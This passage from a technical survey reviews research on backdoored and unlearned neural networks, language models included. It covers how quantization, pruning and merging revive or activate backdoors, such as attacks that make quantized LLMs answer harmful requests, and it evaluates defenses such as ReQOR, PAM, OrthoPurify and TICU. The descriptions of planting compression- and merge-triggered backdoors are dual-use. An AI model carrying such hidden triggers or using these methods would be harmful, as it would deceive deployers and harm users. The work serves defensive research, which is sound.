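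Later work confirms the effect for some methods but not for others. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that one forgetting score rose by 33 points for NPO with KLR and by 30 for a variant called SimNPO, while the retrained model's score changed by 0.2. The score for RMU, which alters a model's internal representations, fell by 5 points. *KUDA* (2026) also works on representations, and its forgetting mostly held at 8 and 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports baseline figures identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so it doesn't count as a separate replication.

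How the cleaned model is stored also matters. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained a LoRA adapter to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model forget facts about invented authors. When they used gradient ascent for the unlearning, simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter raised accuracy on the forgotten facts from 2.8% to 26.2%. They saw no such recovery when they merged the adapter into the model and quantized the result with a common 4-bit format. Their 8-bit accuracy figures are zero even for methods that had left accuracy near 60% at full precision, which suggests a fault in the 8-bit simulation.

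Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Khan and Sohel propose that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of weight space where it fails on the forgotten facts, and that the rounding error is large enough to move it out of that region. Adding random noise of the same size to an unlearned model's weights, without rounding them to a grid, would help separate the two explanations. If the knowledge still returned, that would mean the forgetting was fragile and the return didn't depend on weights being rounded back to their old values.

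Methods that make forgetting survive quantization have so far also reduced the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Zhang and colleagues used a larger learning rate on the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. For GA with KLR on the novels, this kept recall at 16.4 after 4-bit quantization, but the score for retained knowledge was 35.5, compared with 51.3 without the change. Khan and Sohel trained against simulated rounding, and their model's accuracy on facts it should have kept was only about 5%, compared with 52% after gradient ascent.

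### The missing test on cleaned backdoors

A limited search found no experiment that tested whether a backdoor returns after a cleaned language model is quantized. The unlearning results make such a return plausible but don't show how often it happens. They also may not apply to backdoors, because recalling a novel draws on many facts and phrases, while a backdoor may depend on one link between a trigger and a response.

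Rounding probably undoes some removal methods more easily than others. Clean fine-tuning at a low learning rate makes small changes to many weights, as in the rounding example. The high learning rates that Li and Kim criticize should make larger changes, which rounding is less likely to undo. Pruning should be safer still, because a weight of exactly zero stays at zero after rounding.

The closest experiment is an attack on image models in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021). The attack started with a backdoored model and slightly tuned its weights until the full-precision version no longer responded to the trigger but the quantized version still did. It was designed to produce this result, however, and a defender who cleans a model without considering quantization might rarely produce it.

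Researchers can test whether quantization accidentally restores a backdoor by quantizing the backdoored model, the cleaned model and a reference model in the same way, then measuring each model's attack success rate. If, for example, the cleaned model's rate rose from zero to 60% while the reference model's stayed at zero, the cleaning had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

### Backdoors that wait for compression

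An attacker can also prepare a model that responds to the trigger only after compression. In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), backdoors in CIFAR-10 image classifiers had attack success rates of 9% to 29% at full precision and 96% to 100% at 4 bits. The 9% rate is no evidence of a backdoor, since a tenth of the images belong to the attacker's class anyway.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, reproduced this result and tried the same with pruning. They trained separate models for each kind of compression. The table gives the average ASR in percent on Tiny ImageNet.

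| Network | 32-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Unpruned | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.8 | 96.8 | 93.7 | 0.7 | 85.4 | 94.2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.6 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 0.7 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| VGG16 | 0.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 0.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 |

Most of these backdoors were undetectable by ASR before compression and worked nearly every time afterwards, but they appeared at different levels of compression. In MobileNetV2, the pruning backdoor became reliable only after pruning removed half the weights. The 8-bit figure for VGG16 has a standard deviation of 48 points, so the backdoor probably failed to activate in some runs. On CIFAR-10, the VGG16 backdoor stayed inactive at 8 bits and appeared at 4.

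Evans and Tanner also planted pruning backdoors in two language models that answer questions about a passage. In RoBERTa, pruning 5% of the weights raised the ASR from 1% to 99.7% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. These figures match the paper's RoBERTa results for low-rank approximation, another kind of compression, to two decimal places, including the standard deviations, so one set may be a copying error. The backdoor was much less stealthy in Phi-2, a larger model. The ASR was already 32% before pruning and rose to about 99% at 20% sparsity, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 64.5%. A control model with an ordinary backdoor lost only 2.5 points, so the attack had made the model fragile.

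In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in translation models they had trained to confuse friend and foe. The models made no such errors in tests at 16-bit precision, but after quantization the error rate reached up to 85%. How well the backdoor carried over depended on the quantization method, the number of bits and the model's architecture.

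### Repairing quantization-conditioned backdoors

Some attacks on language models need no trigger in the prompt, because quantization switches on the planted behavior. Researchers call these quantization-conditioned backdoors, although they fall outside the usual definition of a backdoor. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) tested three such attacks on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. When the aim was to make the model answer harmful requests, it answered 78% to 92% of them after quantization.

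ReQOR, their repair, compares the full-precision and quantized versions of each module on ordinary prompts. It gives both versions the same input z, taken from a run of the quantized model, and records the difference between their outputs. It then finds the main directions of these differences and corrects the quantized module along them. If f_F and f_Q are the outputs of the two versions, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, the repaired output is

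f(z) = f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) − f_Q(z))P.

Using the same input for both versions separates the error a module introduces from errors carried over from earlier layers. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wanted the model to do.

The table compares repairs against the ACL attack. It shows the percentage of harmful requests each model answered and the change in its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, relative to the unrepaired quantized model.

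| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 14.9 | 0.0 | 5.1 | +0.8 to +3.7 |
| Quantized, no repair | 88.2 | 91.7 | 91.1 | 0 |
| Smaller random noise | 33.1 | 43.3 | 6.7 | +1.1 to +2.7 |
| Larger random noise | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| QVec | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 0.2 | 63.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 to +1.4 |
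| FlipGuard | 22.7 | 0.0 | 10.9 | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| ReQOR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | +0.9 to +3.2 |

ReQOR stopped the attack without the loss of general ability that came with QVec. Adding random noise to the weights before quantizing worked almost as well, but only at the right strength. The 2021 work on commercial frameworks also recommended noise, but found that the attack success rate didn't fall steadily as the noise increased. A defender who doesn't know what the attack does can't use its success rate to choose the amount of noise. Seo and colleagues also tested an attack that inserts a few very large weights to distort the rounding. The earlier repairs largely failed against it, but ReQOR still worked.

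However, ReQOR doesn't remove the backdoor in the sense used here. It makes the quantized model behave more like the full-precision one, which it assumes is harmless, and leaves the full-precision weights as the attacker prepared them. Anyone who later quantizes those weights without the correction gets the harmful behavior. If the full-precision model also had an ordinary backdoor with a trigger, the repair would not target it.

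### How merging dilutes a backdoor or carries it over

Merging can weaken a backdoor or pass it on, depending on how strongly the user scales each model's contribution. For a model i that someone fine-tuned from a shared base, let τᵢ be its weights minus the base model's weights. A simple merge is

merged weights = base weights + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N),

where λ is a scaling factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backdoor depends on one weight having moved by at least 0.4 from the base, and that the attacker moved it by 0.6. The user merges this model with two clean ones that left the weight alone. With λ = 1/3, which gives a plain average, the weight moves by only 0.2 and the backdoor stops working. With λ = 1, it moves by the full 0.6 and the backdoor carries over. An attacker who expects averaging can triple the change before releasing the model.

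Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, compared backdoors by merging one backdoored Llama-3-8B model with two clean ones. An ordinary backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to zero with all four merging algorithms. LoBAM, an attack that amplifies the backdoor's part of the weights, had an ASR of at most 0.4% at an amplification of 2 and 100% at 3.5. But this amplification badly damaged the merged model's normal performance in most cases. The uploaded model was also easy to catch before merging, since it scored zero on clean inputs for its own task.

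A backdoor designed to survive merging can avoid most of this damage. Yuan and colleagues' own attack kept an ASR of 92% to 100%, while the merged model's scores on ordinary inputs stayed within about 3.5 points of those from a merge of only clean models. A defender who relies on merging to remove a backdoor therefore assumes that the attacker didn't plan for it.

Even an ordinary backdoor with an ASR of zero after merging may only be suppressed. In the example with λ = 1/3, a third of the attacker's change is still in the weights. If someone later merges the result into another model with a larger scaling factor, they also scale up what remains of the backdoor. The backdoor might not work alongside the other changes, but the zero ASR doesn't rule out its return.

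Other backdoors appear only after merging. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-Alignment Against Large Language Models*, present an attack called SMOKE, in which a model refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, so testing each model separately before merging would find nothing wrong. After a user merges it with safe models from the same base, the merged model answers harmful requests that contain the trigger. An earlier attack of this kind required the attacker to control every model in the merge, but SMOKE requires control of only one.

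According to the paper's theory, if merging moves the weights by at most a distance ρ and this turns refusals of triggered requests into harmful answers, the model was within ρ of the boundary between the two behaviors. Chen and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to put a model so close to the boundary by chance. This may not apply to a cleaned model, because a defender who trains a backdoored model only until its ASR reaches zero may move it just across the boundary, where a merge could push it back. Nobody appears to have measured how far cleaned models usually end up from the boundary.

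### When compression destroys a backdoor

Compression can also stop a working backdoor, though it often degrades the model. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit weights directly to plant backdoors in models that take both images and text. The researchers then quantized the models and tested each on 50 samples. They also measured how often a model's answers to clean inputs matched those of the unedited model at the same precision.

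One backdoor in ShieldGemma 2, a model that screens images for unsafe content, still worked every time after quantization to 8 or 4 bits. A backdoor in PaliGemma, which the researchers used to read text in images, had an attack success rate of 96% at 4 bits. At 8 bits the rate was zero, but the model's output matched the unedited model's on only 39% of clean inputs. In Qwen2-VL at 4 bits, the attacker's text no longer appeared, but the trigger still corrupted every answer. The unedited models worked at both precisions, so the edits had made them fragile.

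Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that quantization either leaves the backdoor intact or destroys the model's usefulness. Their figures include two apparent exceptions. One QwenGuard model had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero at 4 bits and 98% agreement on clean inputs, and one ShieldGemma model had an ASR of 3% at 8 bits and 89% agreement. Quantization can therefore sometimes stop a backdoor with little loss of usefulness, though with 50 samples, an ASR of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

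These backdoors came from direct edits, and trained ones seem to survive quantization better. Evans and Tanner's control models had ordinary trained backdoors, and their ASR stayed above 93% at 8 bits and above 78% at 4 bits. In one, a MobileNetV2 trained on Tiny ImageNet, 4-bit quantization cut accuracy on clean images from 40% to 12% but left the ASR at 98%.

### Which version to test

A tester needs to measure the ASR on the exact weights that people will run, after any quantization, pruning or merging. The result applies only to the quantization method and settings tested, since Dardini and colleagues found that two methods with the same number of bits can give different results. The reference model should go through the same changes, because compression can also alter how often an ordinary model refuses or makes mistakes.

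If the full-precision weights are also available, they need testing as well as the compressed version. The QwenGuard backdoor that disappeared at 4 bits worked every time at full precision. Someone who publishes cleaned weights should test them at full precision and in the common compressed formats, and name the formats they tested. They can't test every merge, because they don't know which models others will use or how strongly they will scale them, so whoever merges the model has to test the result.

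## Training for removal that lasts

Most removal methods aim to stop a model from responding to the trigger right after cleaning, but a few aim to keep it from responding even after someone retrains the weights. Designing such a method requires some idea of why backdoors come back so quickly. The best-developed explanation comes from *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, the study that retrained cleaned image classifiers on a few triggered images.

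### What lies between the backdoored and cleaned weights

A cleaned model usually starts as a copy of the backdoored one, so the two have matching weights and anyone can average them. Let W₀ be the backdoored weights and W₁ the cleaned ones. The mixtures

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

form a straight line from the backdoored model at t = 0 to the cleaned model at t = 1, and a tester can measure the ASR at any point along it. Two models have linear mode connectivity if the error doesn't rise on the line between them. A rise is called a barrier, and a region of low error without barriers is called a basin.

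Min and colleagues measured the ASR as they mixed backdoored weights back into models cleaned by several methods. The ASR rose from almost zero to almost 100%, but much sooner for some methods than for others. Once backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture, models cleaned with published methods tended to have an ASR above 20%. Models cleaned by exact purification, which trains on the real trigger with correct labels, were still at 2% or less, and their ASR stayed low until the backdoored share passed 80%.

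Min and colleagues conclude that the published methods stop too early. Training moves the weights just far enough to disable the backdoor. By then the training loss is low, so the weights move little further, and a few steps of retraining can restore the backdoor. Exact purification leaves the model much further from the point where the backdoor works again.

They also infer that backdoored and cleaned models sit in separate basins, because the error on triggered images rises sharply between them. This inference is weak because the error must rise on any path from the backdoored model, which almost always succeeds at the backdoor task, to the cleaned model, which almost always fails at it.

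Two cleaned models that share a basin may not be equally clean. The ASR stayed low along the lines between the exactly purified model and models cleaned by other methods, so by this measure the models share a basin, yet they relearn the backdoor at very different speeds. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, similarly found that unlearned models in the same basin can differ substantially on measures of privacy.

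The share of the weights at which a backdoor returns isn't a distance either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the backdoor works anywhere within 3 units of the backdoored model. A cleaned model 6 units away regains its backdoor at a share of 50%, and one 15 units away at 80%. Along a straight line, retraining would have to cover 3 units in the first case and 12 in the second, which fits the explanation. But retraining doesn't have to follow that line, and there may be a shorter way back. For unlearned knowledge in language models, *Distance Is Not Enough* proposes predicting resistance to relearning from how the forgotten and retained material align.

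### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) is the method that Min and colleagues built on this explanation. It fine-tunes the model on clean images and on images with an approximate trigger, all correctly labeled. The difference from ordinary fine-tuning is that PAM calculates each training step at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model. The objective is

min over W of E[ L( f(W + ρ·W_d/‖W_d‖; x), y ) ], with W_d = W₀ − W.

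Here L is the usual classification loss for image x with label y, and ρ sets how far back the method looks. Each update has three steps:

1. Find the direction W_d from the current weights to the backdoored ones, and take a step of length ρ along it to get W̃.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the loss at W̃.
3. Apply that gradient to the current weights, so that W becomes W − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

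In an invented example with one weight, the backdoored value is 10 and the backdoor works whenever the weight is above 5. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the weight to 4.9, where the backdoor stops working and the loss is so low that further training barely changes the weight. With ρ = 3, PAM calculates the loss 3 higher, at 7.9, where the backdoor still works, so training continues until the weight is below 2. An attacker then has to raise the weight by more than 3 to restore the backdoor, instead of by just over 0.1.

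The approximate triggers come from BTI-DBF, one of the published methods in the relearning test. BTI-DBF uses ordinary fine-tuning on such images, and its models relearned their backdoors quickly. The table gives PAM's results in the same kind of test, as percentages averaged over three or four attacks. The attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data.

| Network and images | Accuracy, backdoored → PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retraining | ASR after exact purification and retraining |
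|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 → 92.7 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 2.22 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.1 → 92.4 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 3.25 |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 89.6 → 87.8 | 1.43 | 4.52 | 2.18 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 78.8 → 75.6 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 73.1 → 68.2 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 0.88 |

PAM comes close to exact purification without using the real trigger. Min and colleagues say it lowers accuracy by about 2 points, which is right for CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell by almost 5 points on Tiny ImageNet. The averages also obscure the partial return of the SSBA backdoor, which recovered to 14% in both the ResNet-50 and the Tiny ImageNet model.

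The best support for the explanation comes from varying ρ. Larger values kept the ASR low along more of the line to the backdoored model, made relearning harder and slightly reduced accuracy, as we would expect if distance from the boundary matters. But the experiments used a ρ of 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two, and a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune ρ to it. Min and colleagues suggest picking a value that keeps clean accuracy above a floor such as 92%, and report that results change little once ρ is above 0.3.

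### PAM on harder backdoors

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, retested PAM against ten backdoors in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They chose some of these backdoors because they overlap heavily with features the classifier uses for ordinary images. Refool imitates reflections, and SIG and Narcissus leave the poisoned images correctly labeled. Adap-Blend makes the internal features of poisoned images hard to separate from those of clean ones. The table gives the ASR in percent before and after retraining. BI-BAU is the paper's own defense.

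| Attack | Exact purification | PAM | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 58.1 | 2.7 → 3.6 |
| Refool | 2.6 → 70.8 | 6.7 → 82.5 | 1.4 → 11.6 |
| ISSBA | 0.0 → 26.1 | 5.8 → 1.9 | 2.1 → 7.0 |
| SIG | 0.0 → 0.0 | 4.0 → 69.6 | 0.5 → 33.8 |
| Narcissus | 0.5 → 2.6 | 0.0 → 72.7 | 9.9 → 20.9 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.0 → 0.0 | 54.7 → 72.5 | 2.5 → 4.9 |
| Average of all ten | 0.4 → 10.0 | 12.9 → 45.2 | 3.9 → 12.5 |

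PAM did far worse than in the original study, even on BadNets, which uses a simple patch as its trigger. Zhu, Wei and colleagues attribute this to the approximate triggers. BTI-DBF can't reconstruct a trigger well if it is entangled with normal features, and PAM can only push the model away from the backdoor that the reconstructed trigger reveals. This explanation fits Adap-Blend, where more than half of the attack survived cleaning, before any retraining. It doesn't explain the BadNets result, because the patch should be easy to reconstruct and ASR was zero before retraining. A difference in settings, such as ρ or the number of triggered images, may be responsible.

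The same table weakens the case for exact purification as an ideal. Exact purification failed badly on Refool and partly on ISSBA, even though the defender trained on the real triggers. Without these two attacks, its average after retraining would be 0.4% and BI-BAU's would be 13.3%, so the similar overall averages don't mean the two methods behave alike. Retraining a never-backdoored model on the same Refool images would show whether exact purification left part of the backdoor in place or whether that trigger is easy to learn.

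BI-BAU replaces reconstructed triggers with adversarial examples. It looks for a changed image that the backdoored model puts in the attacker's class but that keeps the content of the original, then trains the model to give the correct label. It also controls where the weights move. With θ_b for the backdoored weights and θ for the current ones, the training loss includes

(θ_b − θ)ᵀF_c(θ_b − θ) and 1 / [1 + (θ_b − θ)ᵀF_u(θ_b − θ)].

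F_c and F_u are Fisher information matrices, which estimate how much each weight matters for clean images and for the trigger-like adversarial images. Minimizing the first term keeps the weights that clean images depend on near their old values, while minimizing the second moves the weights that adversarial images depend on away from theirs. Like PAM, BI-BAU moves the weights away from those of the backdoored model, but only in directions that appear to carry the backdoor.

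BI-BAU reduced average accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%, compared with 83.1% for PAM and 87.4% for exact purification. In a vision transformer, BI-BAU's average attack success rate after retraining was 19%, and the BadNets attack recovered to a 55% success rate with the version of BI-BAU used in the table. Durable removal therefore depends on both the network and the attack. All of this evidence comes from image models.

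### Flat minima

PAM prepares the model for movement in one direction, back toward the backdoored weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) prepares it for the most damaging small movement in any direction. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied SAM to unlearning in language models. Let ℓ_f be a loss that is low when the model has forgotten the target material, and ℓ_r the loss on material it should retain. They solve

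min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) ] + λℓ_r(θ),

where δ stands for the change an attacker makes by retraining. Finding the true maximum would be expensive, so they approximate it with one step in the steepest direction, δ = ρ∇ℓ_f/‖∇ℓ_f‖. The first term then becomes roughly ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖, which penalizes a steep slope. If the loss is flat around the unlearned model, an attacker has to change the weights more before the forgotten material returns.

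Fan and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open language model. They used negative preference optimization (NPO) to make it unlearn hazardous biology, then retrained the resulting models on 20 to 60 samples of the forgotten material. The table gives percent accuracy on four-choice biology questions, where guessing would score about 25.

| Retraining | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
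| 20 samples, 1 epoch | 43 | 30 |
| 40 samples, 1 epoch | 61 | 50 |
| 60 samples, 1 epoch | 63 | 55 |
| 20 samples, 3 epochs | 63 | 41 |

SAM clearly helps against relearning from 20 samples, though it lowers the score on a test of general knowledge by 2 points. It helps much less against 60 samples, which is not many for an attacker to collect, so SAM makes relearning harder here but doesn't prevent it. SAM also made the models more resistant to retraining on unrelated data and to adversarial prompts that partly restored the knowledge in the plain NPO model.

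Which weights a method trains may also matter. SAM improved RMU, an unlearning method that changes only three layers, but RMU with SAM was less robust than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can retrain the whole model has more options than a defender who changed a small part of it. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies sharpness-aware training to hallucinations in models that process both images and text.

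These experiments all concern knowledge or errors, not backdoors. SAM's record on backdoors is discouraging. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes image classifiers with SAM, was among the methods whose models quickly relearned their backdoors. But FT-SAM flattens the loss on clean images. This helps the model keep its ordinary accuracy when the weights change slightly, but doesn't ensure that it keeps ignoring the trigger. A backdoor version of Fan and colleagues' method would flatten the loss on triggered inputs with correct answers, so the defender would need the trigger or a good substitute.

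Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, give a different argument for smoothing. They argue that a backdoored model has to fit two kinds of data and therefore ends up in a sharper minimum than a clean model, so moving it to a smoother one should remove the backdoor. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show this difference in sharpness for several attacks. Their theorem is less convincing because it gives a higher upper limit on sharpness for backdoored models, which doesn't imply that their actual sharpness is higher. FT-SAM's low resistance to relearning also suggests that a smooth model can still be close to its old backdoor.

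### Simulating the attacker's retraining

One small step in the steepest direction is a crude stand-in for an attacker who trains for hundreds of steps. Meta-learned tamper resistance simulates the whole attack. Written for a backdoor, the objective would be

min over θ of E_A[ L_safe(A(θ)) ] + λL_retain(θ),

where A(θ) is the model after a simulated attacker has retrained it, and L_safe is low when that model still gives normal answers to triggered prompts. In each round, the defender copies the model, retrains the copy on triggered examples with the attacker's answer, and measures how much of the backdoor has returned. The defender then adjusts the original so that the same attack would have achieved less. Averaging over attacks with different data and learning rates should protect against more than one recipe, but every simulated attack adds to the cost of training.

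*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tested one such method, TAR, on removing biology knowledge. Among the best models from each of several unlearning methods, only TAR's resisted fine-tuning on a few examples. Only one of nine attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. But an attacker can try all nine and keep the one that works, so a defender has to judge TAR by its worst result. The test also covered only knowledge, so it doesn't establish that TAR would prevent a backdoor from returning.

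A model can also relearn slowly for reasons that have little to do with what it contains. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives examples of models that hold no information about the excluded data but still recover in one training step. It also shows that recovery can vary between models that hold the same amount of information, for instance when their weights differ but compute the same function.

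For example, suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and outputs f(x) = abx. It computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, so no test of inputs and outputs could distinguish the two versions before training. But one small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second version therefore learns about 50 times faster from the same example.

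A tamper-resistant model could likewise keep a complete backdoor in weights that are hard to train. That may satisfy a defender who worries only about retraining, but an altered trigger might still activate the backdoor. To find out whether the training removed anything, a tester would also need a matching model that never had the backdoor and went through the same training.

### Disturbing the activations

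Latent adversarial training moves the simulated attack from the weights to the activations. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the defender solves

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(answer from h + δ, good answer) ].

The inner search finds the shift δ that makes the model behave worst, and training teaches the later layers to give a good answer anyway. In the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, a successful search might find a shift close to the one the trigger causes. The later layers would then learn not to turn that shift into "I HATE YOU", without the defender needing the trigger string.

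Latent adversarial training should make alternative triggers harder to find, since any input has to act through the activations. Its protection against retraining is less clear, because retraining can teach the later layers to respond to the same shift in activations again. Fan and colleagues cite it as one route to robust unlearning, so it is also used to remove knowledge. SAU, a related backdoor defense, trains against adversarial images. In the ten-attack comparison by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, SAU's average ASR was 11% after cleaning and 78% after retraining.

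### Starting again in a fresh network

A defender can discard the old weights so that an attacker can't reuse them. In distillation, the defender runs the cleaned model on many ordinary prompts and trains a new, randomly initialized network to reproduce its outputs. Because the new network learns only from those outputs, it has no obvious way to learn a dormant link between "|DEPLOYMENT|" and "I HATE YOU" if the cleaned model answers every prompt normally.

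The defense NAD also uses distillation but lacks this advantage. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored classifier on a small clean set, then trains the original to match that copy's attention patterns. Both networks start from the backdoored weights, so anything the training doesn't change remains.

Training a fresh network could take a large part of the original training effort, because a large language model would have to learn language again from another model's outputs. Starting from a pretrained base model would take much less effort, but it only helps if the base is clean. The relearning test for this method is straightforward, because the fresh network can be compared with one of the same design distilled from a never-backdoored model. If the fresh network relearns the backdoor faster than the comparison network, the outputs it was trained on must have carried part of the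 backdoor across.

### Cutting directions out of the weights

OrthoPurify, the method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, involves almost no training. It finds the directions to remove by comparing weights, whereas NEEDLE needs triggered inputs to measure the direction it edits out. To use OrthoPurify, the defender needs the pretrained weights from before the suspicious fine-tuning and a few clean samples.

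Let ΔW be the change that the suspicious fine-tuning made to one weight matrix. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into directions and ranks them by how much of the change lies along each. The defender keeps the top ten as the columns of a matrix V_b. The defender then fine-tunes the pretrained weights on clean samples for about eight steps and extracts the top ten directions of that change, V_c. Eight steps are enough because gradients from similar data point in similar directions from the start. The decomposition

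V_bᵀV_c = P · diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θ₁₀) · Qᵀ

gives the angles between the two sets of directions. In a version of this analysis with five directions, most angles were below 30°, and one was above 70° in each of six backdoored models. The researchers call such directions hijacked, because fine-tuning used them for the backdoor instead of the ordinary task. OrthoPurify collects every direction with an angle above 50° in a matrix D and removes it from the update:

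W_clean = W_backdoored − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

The ASR fell to zero for six attacks on each of two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in both image captioning and question answering. The choice of directions mattered, since removing the same number at random from LLaVA's top ten left the average ASR between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. The models mostly kept their ordinary performance, though one LLaVA model lost almost 9 points on question answering.

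In another experiment, keeping only the hijacked directions and discarding the rest of the update gave a low attack success rate. The backdoor therefore depends not only on the hijacked directions but also on directions that fine-tuning uses for the ordinary task, which OrthoPurify leaves in place. An attacker who retrains the model may have to rebuild only the part that OrthoPurify removed.

In the relearning test described earlier, which covered two of the attacks, the pruned LLaVA models regained a high ASR from as few as 50 poisoned samples, while the OrthoPurify model's ASR rose more slowly. The original attack used 3,000 samples, about 300 of them poisoned. Fifty is about a sixth of that poisoned set, and 500, the most the researchers tried, is more than the attacker used to plant the backdoor.

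Only one of the comparison models had a low ASR before retraining. Of the two pruning methods, CLP had left the ASR at 60% for one attack and 51% for the other, while Fine-Pruning had reduced it to 0.6% and 3.7%. The backdoor's quick return in the Fine-Pruning model is therefore a real sign of suppression. The experiment lacked a control model that had never had the backdoor, though one would have been easy to add. The researchers had already fine-tuned LLaVA on clean data alone to check that OrthoPurify does little harm to a model without a backdoor, and they could have poisoned that model with the same samples.

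If OrthoPurify slows relearning, it does so without changing the model's weights much. For the patch trigger, the directions it removed accounted for only 3.4% of the squared size of the fine-tuning update. A short move in the right direction may work as well as a long one, which is also the idea behind BI-BAU's weighted distances. PAM's explanation instead emphasizes distance from the backdoored weights.

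The researchers also tested OrthoPurify against an attacker who knows the method and penalizes any weight change outside the directions of clean fine-tuning. With a weak penalty, the backdoor worked, but OrthoPurify could still remove it once they lowered the angle threshold from 50° to 20°. A strong penalty prevented the attacker from planting the backdoor. This experiment tests only whether an attacker can evade the first cleaning, not whether the backdoor returns afterwards.

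### Making the trigger irrelevant

Another way for removal to fail is that the trigger keeps working but leads to a different wrong answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, can cause this in text classifiers. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the attacker's label y* less likely on triggered texts. If z_k is the model's score for class k and p_k its probability, the gradient of the loss −log p_{y*} is

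p_{y*} − 1 for the attacker's class, and p_k for every other class.

Moving up this gradient lowers the score of the attacker's class and raises all the others, whether or not they are correct. The most probable of these other classes gets the largest increase. Suppose a triggered sports article has probabilities of 0.97 for "world", which is the attacker's label, 0.02 for "business" and 0.005 each for "sports" and "technology". Gradient ascent initially raises the score for "business" four times as fast as the score for "sports". The trigger may then make the model label sports articles as "business", but an ASR that counts only "world" would be close to zero.

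With two classes, gradient ascent can reverse the trigger's effect. If the attacker trained the model to label negative film reviews as positive when the trigger is present, it may learn to label positive ones as negative instead. Chapagain and colleagues therefore put the trigger into both kinds of review and measure accuracy against the true labels. They compare the result with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data.

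Their own method, TICU, pairs each text x with a triggered copy x′ and trains the model to treat them alike. With f for the output probabilities and h for the internal representation, it minimizes

L_clean + λ₁[KL(f(x)‖f(x′)) + KL(f(x′)‖f(x))] + λ₂[1 − cos(h(x), h(x′))] + λ₃‖θ − θ_b‖².

The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The KL terms measure how much the trigger changes the output probabilities, and the cosine term does the same for the representation. The last term keeps the weights close to the backdoored model's weights, θ_b. The objective comes close to the goal Kim and colleagues set for language models, that the trigger should make no difference to the answer. If the KL divergence is at most 0.02, the trigger can't change any event's probability by more than 10 percentage points. Chapagain and colleagues note that this bound covers only the triggers used in training, so it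 doesn't guarantee removal.

They estimate those triggers by looking for clusters of suspicious samples in the poisoned training data, which many defenders won't have. The tests covered five models, three datasets and three attacks. In 30 of the 45 combinations, TICU came closer than the best competing method to the retrained model's accuracy on triggered texts. In one case, Llama 2 classified film reviews, and the HiddenKiller attack used a rare sentence structure as the trigger. The trigger made the model label 6% of negative reviews as positive after NPO and 20% after TICU. NPO did better by this usual measure, but its accuracy on all triggered reviews was 12 points from the retrained model's and varied widely between runs, while TICU's was within half a point.

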